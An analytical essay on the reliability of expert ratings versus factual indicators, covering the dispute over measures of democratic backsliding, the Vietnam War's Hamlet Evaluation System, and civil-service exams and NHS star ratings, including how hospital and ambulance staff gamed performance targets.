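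But researchers can count the closure of 20 outlets. Nicaragua shows that Little and Meng counted the wrong things about the media, and is weaker evidence against counting itself. They agree that researchers should collect more records on civil liberties, and suggest the state's share of media ownership. Courts would be harder to measure this way. Researchers can count the judges a president dismisses, but a judge who keeps her job and rules as the president wants leaves no such record. If that president then loses an election, a count of electoral turnovers would indicate a healthy democracy even though the court is still full of his allies.

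Freedom House also tries to limit its analysts' discretion by letting them change a score only for a real event or the culmination of a gradual change, with evidence of its effect. This rule prevents analysts from lowering a country's score on mood alone. It does less to address the problem Fariss raised, because better monitoring uncovers more real events each year even if governments behave no worse.

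### China's perfect score

Knutsen and colleagues checked how Little and Meng's composite scores particular countries and found implausible results. China gets a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. V-Dem's index gives it 0.10 for that year. Only four of the 12 indicators have data for China, and all four are easy to meet, such as having a rule for replacing the leader. Turkey's best score, 0.95, is for 1980, when the army seized power.

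Little and Meng warned against using the composite to score individual countries. They repeat the warning in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their answer to the replies, and say that nobody has disputed their central finding that electoral competition has not declined. Knutsen and colleagues ask how a measure that is unsuitable for scoring individual countries can describe the global trend.

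An average of flawed scores can still track change if the errors are random or stay constant. A score that stays at 1.00 for 35 years is absurd, but it adds nothing to any rise or fall in the world average. An error that changes over time can distort the trend. China's score dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 in 2018, after the country abolished presidential term limits. Because China had about 18% of the world's people, this alone would lower a population-weighted average by about 0.045. Little and Meng's population-weighted average does fall from about 2018, and most of that fall disappears when they leave out China and India.

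Missing data are a more serious problem for the trend. The median entry for a country and year lacks two of the 12 indicators, and 43% of entries lack at least a quarter of them. Knutsen and colleagues found that data are more often missing where V-Dem's score is falling, so the composite may miss some of the decline. This finding relies on V-Dem's scores, which are themselves in dispute. Still, a drift in those scores that affected all countries equally would not explain why the declining countries have more missing data.

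They also dispute that records are free of judgement. In the election dataset that supplies several of Little and Meng's indicators, two coders agreed on 83% of cases on average, ranging from 58% to 98% depending on the question. Recorded facts can also become less informative over time. For example, some researchers look for election fraud in the pattern of digits in reported results, but once they publish the method, officials can invent numbers that pass the test.

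Little and Meng find this objection puzzling because V-Dem separates factual items from expert-coded ones and treats only the latter as containing coder error. They have a point. An 83% agreement rate means the records contain some judgement, but they are still less open to a change of mood than answers about whether an election was fair overall.

### Predicting the experts from observable facts

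Weitzel and colleagues avoid choosing weights for the facts by estimating how experts translated facts into scores in earlier years, then applying the same translation to later years. For this method, called observable-to-subjective score mapping, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to reproduce the experts' scores from 26 observable indicators. Most of the indicators concern elections, such as parties' vote shares, the number of consecutive elections and whether power changed hands.

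The model was trained only on years before 2000, before talk of backsliding became common. For 2000 to 2022, it received only the observable facts. If the recent decline came purely from coders becoming more pessimistic, the predicted scores should not fall.

Scores based on combined objective metrics fell later and by less than those of V-Dem and Freedom House. The table covers 2001 to 2022 and also includes Polity, whose regime ratings the Political Instability Task Force used to forecast state collapse. All scores run from 0 to 1.

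| Index | Experts' peak | Experts' latest score | Predicted peak | Predicted for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 (2022) | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 |
| Polity | 0.710 (2015) | 0.705 (2018) | 0.710 (2016) | 0.688 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 (2022) | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 |

The predicted V-Dem score fell by 0.011 from its peak, while the experts' scores fell by 0.037. The change in the predicted score also depends on the starting year. Between 2012 and 2022 it rose slightly, from 0.533 to 0.542. Weitzel and colleagues see evidence of a slight downturn since 2018, but suggest that "stasis" would be a better headline than backsliding. Little and Meng answer that the downturn is well within the estimates' margin of error, and that political scientists would not normally accept such weak evidence for a claim.

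Freedom House's scores differ much more from the prediction, and the gap widens from about 2006. Around that time, Freedom House reworded some questions and guidelines and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. Weitzel and colleagues suspect these changes altered its standards, which would make its scores unreliable for comparing the 1990s with the 2010s. The newer standards might still be better.

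The method tests whether experts have been consistent, but not whether they were ever right. A model fitted to ratings reproduces the raters' consistent mistakes, so if coders before 2000 overrated countries with orderly elections, the model's predictions for such countries in 2020 will also be too high. A constant bias of this sort does not create a trend by itself, but it can hide one if more governments learn to keep their elections orderly while weakening the rest of their democratic institutions.

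The gap of 0.048 between V-Dem's score and the predicted score in 2022 could come from stricter coders or from losses that the 26 facts miss. Hungary suggests that the facts miss losses at least sometimes. It is one of the countries where the predicted score is clearly higher than the V-Dem coders' score, and Little and Meng themselves believe that it has backslid.

Weitzel and colleagues argue that serious media restrictions should help the governing party in elections, so their effects should appear in the model's predictions after an election or two. They also found that a model trained on periods when democracy was spreading still predicted the downturns between the world wars and in the 1970s, which shows that it can track a reversal. But the current dispute is about changes that are hard to observe, unlike the coups and cancelled elections in those downturns.

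### Testing the coders

Several researchers have tested directly whether coders have become more pessimistic. Knutsen and colleagues reasoned that coders who had would lower their old scores, which V-Dem allows. Fewer than 1.4% of coders had revised their scores on any of the relevant questions since 2019, and those who had did not consistently lower them. But most coders may never look back at their old scores. Someone who gave a country a 3 in 2010 and would now give the same conditions a 2 can enter a 2 for the new year and leave the 3 unchanged.

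Their other main test is whether the decline is spread across all countries. A bias shared by coders should lower every country's score, yet between 2012 and 2022 V-Dem's index fell significantly in 32 countries, rose significantly in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. That pattern fits real events in particular countries better than general pessimism among coders. But the average fall of 0.037 is too small to be significant in most individual countries, so bias could have slightly lowered scores everywhere while some countries also experienced real declines. The test is therefore evidence that coder bias does not explain the whole decline, but it cannot rule out that bias explains part of it.

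A different worry is that V-Dem attracts the most pessimistic academics. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) used surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, which asked political scientists to rate 13 countries and say whether they had coded for V-Dem or would be willing to. Those willing to code for V-Dem gave all 13 countries higher average ratings than those who were not. Political scientists who often tweeted about American democracy rated it at 66 out of 100, compared with 65 for those who did not use Twitter.

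These results make it unlikely that V-Dem recruits unusually pessimistic experts. But as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge, the results cannot show whether political scientists as a whole have become stricter, because the comparison group would have become stricter too.

The most direct study so far is an experiment on V-Dem's own coders, by a team that includes several people who work on V-Dem. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 coders, about a fifth of the 2024 total. Of those surveyed, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and those who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about their own country. To find out which belief affects the other, the team asked a random half about the world first, to put global decline in their minds, and the other half about their own country first.

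Coders rated the trend in their own country on a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement). Those who had just thought about the world gave an average rating of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.11 to 0.02, so the effect could be zero or fairly large.

The survey also asked whether local restaurants had improved. When experts thought about global democracy first, that rating was 0.63 instead of 0.71, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that a gloomy question can affect experts' views of restaurants but not of the subject they know best. The data don't really support this contrast, because the effects on the two ratings, 0.08 for restaurants and 0.04 for the experts' own subject, are too close to tell apart in a sample this size.

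It is also a weak test of Little and Meng's claim, because one survey question adds little to the years of alarming news that concern them. Most coders in both groups already believed in a global decline.

Marquardt and colleagues also compared these beliefs with the change in each coder's actual V-Dem scores between 2012 and 2023. For questions in V-Dem's liberal democracy index, the coefficient was 0.16 for the coder's view of her own country and 0.09 for her view of the world. For the eight questions that seemed most open to bias because they were vague, the figures were 0.16 and 0.12. Coders seem to rely mainly on what they know about their own country, though general mood may influence them more when a question is vague. But the survey came after the coding, and a coder who sees her own country decline may conclude that the world is declining too.

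Little and Meng welcome this kind of work but argue that none of the tests in the 2024 exchange directly addressed a bias that changes over time. The later experiment comes closer to doing so but does not settle the question. V-Dem's 2026 methodology document refers users to a separate 2024 analysis by Tetteh and Edgell of whether such a bias is plausible.

### The argument in 2026

V-Dem's headlines have become more alarming since the exchange. SweDev's *V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the latest edition, says global democracy has fallen to its late-1970s level and nearly three-quarters of the world's people lived under autocratic rule at the end of 2025. A press release on idw, a German science news service, adds that 18 countries, including Brazil and Poland, are becoming more democratic.

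These figures come from the same expert-based method, so they cannot be used to test the claim that its standards have drifted. According to the release, V-Dem also scores election items only in national election years, so the American ones did not change in 2025, and any fall in the American score that year came from other items. The congressional elections in November 2026 will provide new data for both V-Dem's coders and the turnover counts.

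Some scholars think the whole debate exaggerates the bad news about democracy. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, a favorable reply to Little and Meng's article, argues that disappointed observers earlier mistook the end of democracy's expansion for a decline. It acknowledges that democracy has since weakened in Hungary, India and Poland and collapsed in Thailand and Venezuela.

The philosopher Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, questions what Little and Meng mean by "objective". She says the word can mean that the observer is detached, that the method is reliable, or that the account is accurate. Little and Meng worry about detachment, and V-Dem's statistical corrections address reliability, but neither guarantees accuracy. Crasnow proposes judging a measure by how well it fits theory, other findings and its practical uses. She compares this to the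 history of the thermometer, in which scientists began with the unreliable sensation of heat, built instruments, and used the results to correct their initial judgments.

If a new index implied that democracies often go to war with each other, which political scientists believe they rarely do, its makers would have to explain why. Checking an index against existing theories and findings in this way could expose one that rated China perfectly democratic. It would be less useful for detecting a gradual change in standards across the whole profession, because those theories and findings might change along with the scores. Crasnow says that her account neither vindicates V-Dem nor shows whether democracy is eroding.

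More practical proposals concern the evidence behind each score. V-Dem's coders do not record which facts led them to a rating, so outsiders cannot check whether the same behaviour earned a 3 in 2005 and a 2 in 2020. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose having AI models collect facts, with references, for each country and year, for the coders to verify. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) tried replacing the coders with AI models in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, and found that the models have leanings of their own. Models trained on the past decade's news and scholarship could also have absorbed the pessimism that Little and Meng suspect in human coders.

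V-Dem could test for drift more directly with the fictional cases it already uses. If the same coders rated the same fictional country every few years, without seeing their earlier answers, any steady fall in its score would have to come from a change in the coders.

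## From advisers' grades to a questionnaire in the Vietnam War

Another way to stop standards from drifting is to ask raters for facts and use a fixed rule to turn them into a score. American officials in South Vietnam made this change at the start of 1970, after three years of asking army officers for grades.

Both systems scored *pacification*, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control and drive out the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam* (Cooper, Corson and colleagues, 1972), a review for the US Department of Defense, describes how badly earlier reporting had failed. In the early 1960s American officials relied on figures from South Vietnamese province and district chiefs, whom President Diem pressed hard to show progress. After a coup overthrew Diem in November 1963, the director of the CIA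 concluded that the chiefs had felt obliged to "create statistics" that their government would like. The chiefs were in effect supplying staff ratings, since they reported their own results to the people who could dismiss them.

From 1964, American advisers helped to colour in a map showing how firmly the government controlled each area, but the map could be misleading. In one province, an army regiment moved from district to district, staying a few weeks in each. Attacks fell while the soldiers were there, so the map improved, but the attacks resumed once the soldiers left.

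In October 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the CIA to design a new reporting system. The first draft was a questionnaire with 191 yes-or-no questions for each hamlet. An average district had about 50 hamlets, so its adviser would have had to answer some 9,500 questions a month. American officials in Saigon thought this was unmanageable and helped replace the questions with a shorter set of graded scales. The questionnaire of 1970 was therefore partly a return to the approach dropped in 1966.

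### Eighteen letters for every hamlet

The Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967. Each month the US adviser in a district, usually an army officer who worked alongside the South Vietnamese district chief, graded the district's hamlets on 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, such as Viet Cong attacks and the hamlet's defences, and nine concerned development, such as schools, health care and public works. The five grades for each indicator ran from A, the best, to E, the worst. Hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled received the label "VC" instead of grades.

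A short description defined each level. For military incidents, an E meant that armed Viet Cong were in the hamlet at night and sometimes by day, the government had little authority after dark, and the enemy had cut the routes to the hamlet. A C meant long-range fire at night, enemy activity in neighbouring hamlets and occasional sniping on the roads. But a hamlet could have armed men in it every night and still have safe roads. Under the guidance, the adviser had to pick the closest level, so he had to decide which fact mattered more.

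Each hamlet's overall grade was the unweighted average of its 18 indicator grades, with E counted as 1 and A as 5, converted back into a letter. Anything from 2.5 to 3.5 became a C. A hamlet with nine Ds for security and nine Bs for development, for example, would average (9 × 2 + 9 × 4)/18 = 3.0 and get a C. Cooper and colleagues report that officials treated the many C hamlets as relatively secure when they often weren't, and that good development grades sometimes hid a critical security problem.

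Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, found that advisers spent an average of 12.3 hours a month on grading and paperwork, or about 15 minutes per hamlet in a district of 50. Their monthly totals ranged from 45 minutes to 40 hours. Of 39 advisers who gave figures on their visits, 13 visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets in a month.

### The adviser's career

At a conference in Honolulu early in 1966, President Johnson pressed his officials for results from pacification, asking whether they had any "coonskins on the wall" and telling them to come back with dates and numbers. Each adviser's grades passed through a provincial headquarters, where the officer who reviewed them also assessed the adviser's performance. Since an adviser shared some responsibility for progress in his district, his grades were close to being ratings of his own work.

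Pool and colleagues looked for signs that this affected the grades. They were working for the Simulmatics Corporation, an American company the army had hired to test the system, and promised anonymity to everyone they interviewed. Of 40 district advisers, one said that his superior's likely reaction influenced his grades. Two said that their Vietnamese counterparts had pressed them, unsuccessfully, to change a grade. All the provincial staff denied judging advisers by whether grades rose.

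These interviews are weak evidence, because an officer who had inflated his grades would have had good reason to deny it. Pool and colleagues did find one reason to believe the denials, because most provincial headquarters put little emphasis on the grades and hardly anyone used them to make decisions. The researchers warned that this could change. Provincial staff knew little about what advisers did all day and had no standard way of assessing them, so they might start using rising scores as a convenient measure of a good officer.

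### Asking the villagers

To test the advisers' grades, Pool and colleagues sent Vietnamese students from Saigon to 106 hamlets in 28 of the 40 districts, starting in August 1967. The students interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials. American analysts then read the interviews and graded each hamlet by the rules the advisers used. They produced one set of grades from the villagers' answers, another from the hamlet chiefs', and a third from their own judgement of both. The table shows how each set correlated with the advisers' grades.

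| What the advisers graded | Villagers | Hamlet chiefs | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All indicators together | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Security | not available | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Development | not available | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Viet Cong military incidents | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Education | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Refugees' share of the population | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Government information campaigns | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
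| Condition of the main routes | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

Advisers agreed with the others moderately well on security but poorly on development. Pool and colleagues think the grades for education and refugees did better than most because people can count pupils, classrooms and refugees.

The last row does not fit this explanation. Anyone can see whether a road is passable, yet the advisers' assessments of the routes had almost no relation to anybody else's, possibly because the instructions were confusing. Some advisers in the Mekong Delta, where people travel by canal, thought the question was only about roads, although a phrase in brackets on the form included canals. Some advisers also misgraded health care, giving a hamlet an E because no military medical team had visited, even when there was a good government clinic five kilometres away. An item about an easily observed fact can still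 be unreliable if raters misunderstand what they are meant to rate.

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for the country as a whole and down to the level of districts. One of their reasons was that most grades were within one letter of the independent ones. For the villagers' ratings this was true of 68.9% of hamlets, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would have produced 66.8%. (They give exactly the same three percentages for the analysts elsewhere in the study, so one of the tables may have the wrong label.)

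The correlations are better evidence than the percentages, but they have limits too. Pool and colleagues say they tested reliability and not validity, because they had no independent measure of pacification. Their comparison grades were also subjective. A villager might not know what the Viet Cong were doing, or might prefer not to tell a stranger from Saigon, and an analyst then had to convert the villager's answers into letter grades.

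The researchers argue that errors in the comparison grades make the advisers look worse than they were. This is right if the errors are independent. If an adviser and an analyst were equally good judges of security and made unrelated mistakes, a correlation of 0.53 between their grades would mean that each correlated at about 0.73 with the truth. But their mistakes were probably related. Thirty of the 40 advisers said they got information from district chiefs, and 18 named village and hamlet chiefs. The analysts also worked partly from interviews with hamlet chiefs. A chief who told everyone his hamlet was safe would have made the adviser and the analyst agree, whether or not it was true. This may also be why advisers agreed more with chiefs than with ordinary villagers.

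The choice of hamlets, by contrast, probably lowered the correlations. It was too dangerous to send students to hamlets graded E or under Viet Cong control, so the sample included only hamlets graded A to D, and 82% of those were Bs or Cs. Correlations tend to be lower when the cases are all fairly similar. Across the whole country, the correlation between advisers' and analysts' judgments of security would probably have been higher than 0.53, if only because they could all have recognised the worst places. However, the study didn't test how well advisers graded hamlets they could rarely visit.

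### Optimism, but no inflation?

Advisers were more optimistic than the hamlet chiefs and analysts about development, but not about security. But Pool and colleagues found no evidence that advisers raised their grades during their tours. They also argued that a constant difference in standards would not affect trends, which commanders cared about most.

In the researchers' own figures, the difference looks less constant than this. Of 11 advisers who had been in their districts for three months or less, one gave average grades more than a letter above the analysts', compared with six of 17 who had been there longer. In their table of monthly changes by province, upward moves also outnumber downward ones by more than five to one.

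Neither result proves that advisers inflated their grades. The first comes from only 28 districts. Conditions may really have improved during 1967, and an officer who had spent eight months in a district may have seen progress that the analysts missed. Three of the seven advisers who used the widest range of sources were among the optimists, compared with four of the other 21. But officers also had reasons to believe that their own work was succeeding, and that belief could have raised their grades without any dishonesty. The evidence fits either explanation, so "no evidence of inflation" is a fair description only if it isn't taken to mean that inflation has been ruled out.

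Knowledge of the country seems to have helped. In nine districts the military adviser had a civilian colleague, and in all nine his average grade was within one letter of the analysts'. This was true of 11 of the 19 districts without a civilian. Advisers who had studied Vietnamese were within a letter in 14 of 16 districts, and the others in six of 12. The researchers made many such comparisons with few cases, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

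Half the advisers changed some of their predecessors' grades in their first month. A new adviser might have found that the hamlet had changed, or he might have had stricter standards, and nobody in Saigon could tell which. Pool and colleagues suggested a simple remedy. An adviser who had changed his mind about a hamlet, though nothing new had happened there, would put an asterisk beside the new grade. Analysts could then leave those changes out when calculating the trend. V-Dem's coders could mark their own changes in a similar way today.

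### The questionnaire of 1970

By 1968 the system had more critics. Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme, thought they objected less to the grades than to the way officials used the totals to claim "progress", and he admitted there was much truth in this. Critics also complained about the form: over 250 advisers applied the scales in their own ways, which made districts hard to compare, and single grades covered several subjects at once. The system also scored only hamlets, so it ignored large areas where few people lived and much of what happened in village government.

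The revised version, HES-70, replaced the lettered scales with 169 questions about each hamlet and its village. Advisers answered some questions every month and others every three months. The answers about attacks distinguished between shelling, a ground assault that the defenders had repelled, and one that had overrun their position. An adviser could also answer "unknown" or "not applicable". A computer in Saigon, rather than the adviser, then calculated the hamlet's score from his answers, using a method he was not supposed to know.

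This secrecy was deliberate, because an adviser who knew how much each answer counted could work backwards from the score he wanted. Cooper and colleagues thought the design had prevented this. It made gaming harder, but an officer could still guess, without knowing the formula, that reporting fewer attacks would improve the score.

Some questions still needed judgement. One was whether local security forces had behaved badly towards residents, with the possible answers "no", "yes, minor" and "yes, serious". Another was whether the hamlet's militia had fought the enemy and, if so, whether it had performed poorly, satisfactorily or outstandingly. In January 1971 officials issued a glossary to make the answers more uniform. It defined "sporadically" as one to three times a month and "periodically" as once a week or more. "Regularly" meant more than half the time, or three or more times a week,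 although three days out of seven is slightly less than half.

The old system had combined expert ratings by a fixed rule, and the new one combined mostly factual answers by a different fixed rule. Because officials had changed both the items and the formula at once, it would be hard to tell which change caused any improvement in the scores.

### From answers to odds

HES-70 used Bayesian updating, which revises odds with each new answer. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)* lists "Bayesian Score" and "Bayesian Merge" among HES-70's computer programs.

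A simplified version has only two possibilities, that a hamlet is secure or that it is not. Suppose the odds are even before any answers arrive, and that three answers then come in:

| Answer | How much likelier in a secure hamlet | Odds of being secure |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 |
| The hamlet chief sleeps at home | 3 times | 3 to 1 |
| The market opened every week | 2 times | 6 to 1 |
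| Someone fired on the militia post | 0.5 times | 3 to 1 |

The final odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% chance that the hamlet is secure. The questions and numbers in this example are invented. The real system had five levels and many more questions, and it worked in stages. The US National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation* mentions groups of questions called submodels and macromodels, and "decision tables" used in the scoring.

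When two answers overlap, the multiplication counts the same fact twice, as with a school's departing staff and unfilled posts. Many of the 169 questions must have overlapped, since they were all about one small place. Scoring related questions as a group can reduce the problem if the designers choose the groups well.

Someone also had to decide that a chief is three times as likely to sleep at home in a secure hamlet as in an insecure one. If the figure were six, the same three answers would give odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. A researcher could estimate such figures from a few hundred hamlets whose true security was known, but officials needed the system because they lacked that knowledge, so the figures had to come largely from judgement.

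It is not clear who supplied the probabilities. The best clue is a study that Pacific Technical Analysts, a contractor in Honolulu, completed in March 1968. The firm interviewed experts and developed a way of evaluating indicators based on a standard decision model. Cooper and colleagues say that this and other studies helped to prepare the revision, but that officials did not accept all their recommendations. This suggests, but does not prove, that people with experience of pacification probably supplied the probabilities, or at least the first version of them.

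In that case, expert judgement moved from the districts to the design of the formula. A new adviser could no longer change the standard for his hamlets. But an error in one of the formula's probabilities would affect the whole country, whereas the errors of 250 separate advisers would have at least partly cancelled out in the national average.

### Did the scores improve?

Cooper and colleagues quote the American command's manual for HES-70, which describes the system as highly sophisticated and much more objective than its predecessor. Both descriptions concern its design. To show that it was more accurate, someone would have had to compare the scores from both systems with a better measure of security, and there is no sign that anyone did.

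Komer had set up a group in Saigon to test the reliability of the advisers' scores. It sent Vietnamese teams to a district to answer the same questions as the adviser, or to survey people's attitudes and compare them with the scores. But the group's work became more routine after Komer left in mid-1968, about a year before trials of the new questionnaire began.

The two systems ran side by side for the last six months of 1969. If the records for both survive, a historian could see which hamlets' ratings rose or fell when the method changed. NARA says its files for the old system run to December 1969, but the 1969 file has only about half as many records as the 1968 file, so much of the overlap may be missing. Even with complete records, the comparison would show where the systems disagreed but not which was right.

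Later research offers some indirect support for the new data. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, by the political scientists Kalyvas and Kocher, uses them to study the killing of civilians and finds that the violence depended on how much territory each side controlled, as existing theories had predicted. Careless or random answers would probably not have produced this pattern. However, the same advisers supplied the data on both control and killings, and an officer's strong general impression of a hamlet might have influenced both. The pattern also cannot show that the 1970 scores were better than the 1967 grades.

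Cooper and colleagues thought that switching to the questionnaire also had drawbacks. An adviser whose hamlet received a low score did not know which answers had caused it, so he could not tell what to fix. The questionnaire also left out anything an experienced officer had learned about a place that its questions did not cover. They recommended keeping the questionnaire but adding written assessments by well-qualified observers and separate intelligence reports on the enemy's plans.

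### Bombing and the rounding rule

The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found a use for the scores that does not depend on their accuracy. The computer calculated each hamlet's score, between 1 and 5, to several decimal places, but printed it rounded to the nearest whole number. A hamlet at 3.49 became a 3 and one at 3.51 became a 4, though they were practically identical. Officers who planned air strikes used the rounded scores, so they saw a clear difference between the two.

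Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were bombed more than hamlets just above it. Since nothing else should differ much between the two groups, any later gap in their security was probably an effect of the bombing. Dell and Querubin found that the bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity in the hamlets and weakened local government.

The secrecy of the scoring makes this result more convincing. If advisers had known the formula, some might have adjusted an answer to move a hamlet across the cutoff, and the hamlets on either side would then have differed by more than chance. Some doubt remains because many of the later measurements came from the advisers' questionnaires, and an officer who knew that aircraft had bombed a hamlet might have described it more gloomily.

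Dell and Querubin measured the harm that followed when planners acted on a low score. Their study does not show that the score measured security well. Comparing hamlets on either side of a threshold would have worked just as well if the computer had produced its decimals at random, since the bombing would then have been a lottery.

Their result also makes it harder to test the score's accuracy by checking whether hamlets with low scores in 1970 were less secure in 1971. If they were, the score might have correctly identified the dangerous hamlets, or the air strikes it helped attract might have made them dangerous.

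## Reforms in public administration

Civilian governments and international bodies have also changed how they judge people and institutions. In some cases, researchers later found an independent way to check the judgments, which Vietnam's hamlet scores lacked. The table lists four of these changes.

| Reform | Earlier method | New method | What researchers could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil service, from 1883 | Politicians' recommendations | Competitive exams | Misdirected mail, customs revenue, staff turnover |
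| English hospitals, from 2001 | Targets with few consequences | Published star ratings | Waiting times elsewhere in the UK |
| World Bank business index, from 2024 | Experts' answers about the law | Experts' answers plus surveys of firms | Firms' own experience |
| US bank supervision | Examiners' ratings | Ratings alongside models built on accounts | Which banks failed |

### Exams in place of recommendations

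For much of the 19th century, American politicians rewarded their supporters with government jobs and expected part of the salary back for the party. After a disappointed office-seeker assassinated President Garfield, Congress passed the Pendleton Act of 1883, which required competitive exams for some federal posts, limited political dismissals and banned the compulsory payments. An exam mark is closer to a composite of objective metrics than a politician's recommendation, which is an expert rating from someone with a stake in the result.

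The best evidence on the Act comes from the Post Office. The Act applied at first to 23 cities whose post offices had at least 50 workers, and in 1893 President Benjamin Harrison extended it to 556 more. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, compared these cities with others the Act did not yet cover, using yearly counts of mail that each office sent to the wrong place. The clerks who recorded these errors worked for the railway mail service, so a postmaster could not improve his figures by leaving errors unreported.

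Errors fell by 15% to 20% in the reformed offices compared with unreformed offices. Reformed cities were larger, but their errors had followed a similar trend to those in other cities before the reform, and the result held after adjusting for size. The error counts begin in 1879, so only four years of data precede the first wave of reform.

The exams themselves may have contributed little to the improvement. Aneja and Xu found no significant change in the kind of people the offices employed, as far as personnel and census records could show. The improvement was largest in election years, when unreformed offices dismissed many of their experienced clerks. In the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), Xu says that lower turnover seems to be the main cause.

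The Act also covered customs districts with at least 50 employees. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) compared these districts with smaller ones. New staff in posts that required an exam were 11 percentage points less likely to have come from unskilled work, and turnover over two years fell by 27%. But the reformed districts did not collect significantly more revenue per dollar spent. The reform affected only eleven districts, so this estimate is imprecise, and Aneja and Xu point out that an improvement as large as the one they found would fit within its margin of error.

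Customs officials also got around the exams, which did not apply to posts below a certain salary. The share of staff in low-paid posts nearly doubled, and these workers tended to have weaker professional backgrounds. In the 2024 published version of their paper, Moreira and Pérez argue that the reform's incomplete coverage was an important reason for its limited success.

Exams can also be biased. *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?* (Moreira and Pérez, 2022) found that the Act brought in more educated people without connections but fewer people from poorer backgrounds.

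British India offers a more direct test of exams against patronage. Directors of the East India Company nominated the men who would govern its territory until exams replaced nominations in the 1850s. Robertson (2026), in *Civil Service Exams and Bureaucrat Performance*, found that district officers who had entered by exam were 18 percentage points more likely to receive praise in annual evaluations. Those evaluations were also expert ratings, and the superiors who gave them may have known how each officer got his job.

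The other outcomes are mixed. Exam entrants and patronage appointees collected similar amounts of land tax, and whether exam entrants had fewer famines in their districts depends on which famine records Robertson uses. But whichever records he uses, officers with the highest exam marks had about half as much famine in their districts as patronage appointees, while those with the lowest marks did no better than the appointees. If the change of period alone explained the improvement, high and low scorers should have improved about equally. The exam therefore seems to have measured something useful.

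### Stars for English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) had used performance indicators since the 1980s, but they had few consequences for managers. From 2001, the government gave each NHS trust zero to three stars a year, based on about 50 targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that a small group of "key targets" mattered most and that a wider set of indicators made up a "balanced scorecard". Managers of trusts with poor results risked dismissal and public shame.

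For ambulance services, one key target was to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* gives the scoring rule for the final year. A service got two penalty points for "underachieving" on a key target and six for "significantly underachieving". Four points meant one star, and six or more meant none. So a service got no stars for missing a single key target badly, but one star for narrowly missing two.

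Reported waiting times fell sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list for planned hospital admission in England had waited more than a year. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares were 10%, 16% and 22%.

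The eight-minute ambulance response target dates from 1996, yet some services met it for only 40% of calls in 1999–2000. After it became a key target in the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. The indicator was much the same in both periods, so the improvement probably came from the consequences attached to it.

Critics point to other explanations for the shorter waits. *Space, place and (waiting) time* notes that the government announced a large increase in health spending in 2000. It also cites research that found little increase in hospitals' overall activity, and says hospitals met the targets partly by treating patients who had waited longest before those with more urgent needs. But the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's work, has "no doubt" that the targets reduced waiting in England.

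Patients' reports suggest that the improvement was partly real but that the official figures overstated performance. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts reported that 90% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Two years later, the official figure had risen to 96% and the survey figure to 77%.

I think the targets did shorten waits, since the proven falsification is too limited to explain the whole difference from the rest of the UK. The stars were a much poorer guide to hospitals' overall quality. Bevan and Hood cite a 2004 study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

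### How people game a score

Gaming often begins without anyone lying, when people move effort from work that isn't measured to work that is. One English hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and this is probably an underestimate. Schools do something similar on a smaller scale when they drill pupils for a test.

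The next step is to reclassify cases. Ambulance services had to decide which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some hospitals had to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours, so they put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. American customs officials similarly reclassified jobs by hiring people into grades that required no exam.

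Thresholds attract manipulation because a tiny change can turn a missed target into a met one. Suppose an ambulance service reaches 70% of urgent calls within eight minutes and the target is 75%. To meet it, the service has to speed up one call in twenty or change the recorded times of that many calls from 8:30 to 7:59. Inspectors found signs of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts. In some of these trusts, a graph of response times spiked at eight minutes and then dropped suddenly. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where one ambulance could reach more people in time, which would have made rural patients wait longer.

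Finally, people falsify the data. In 2001, auditors found that nine NHS trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some junior staff had followed incorrect procedures, but other changes looked deliberate. In a later check of 41 trusts, auditors found errors in 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting in three.

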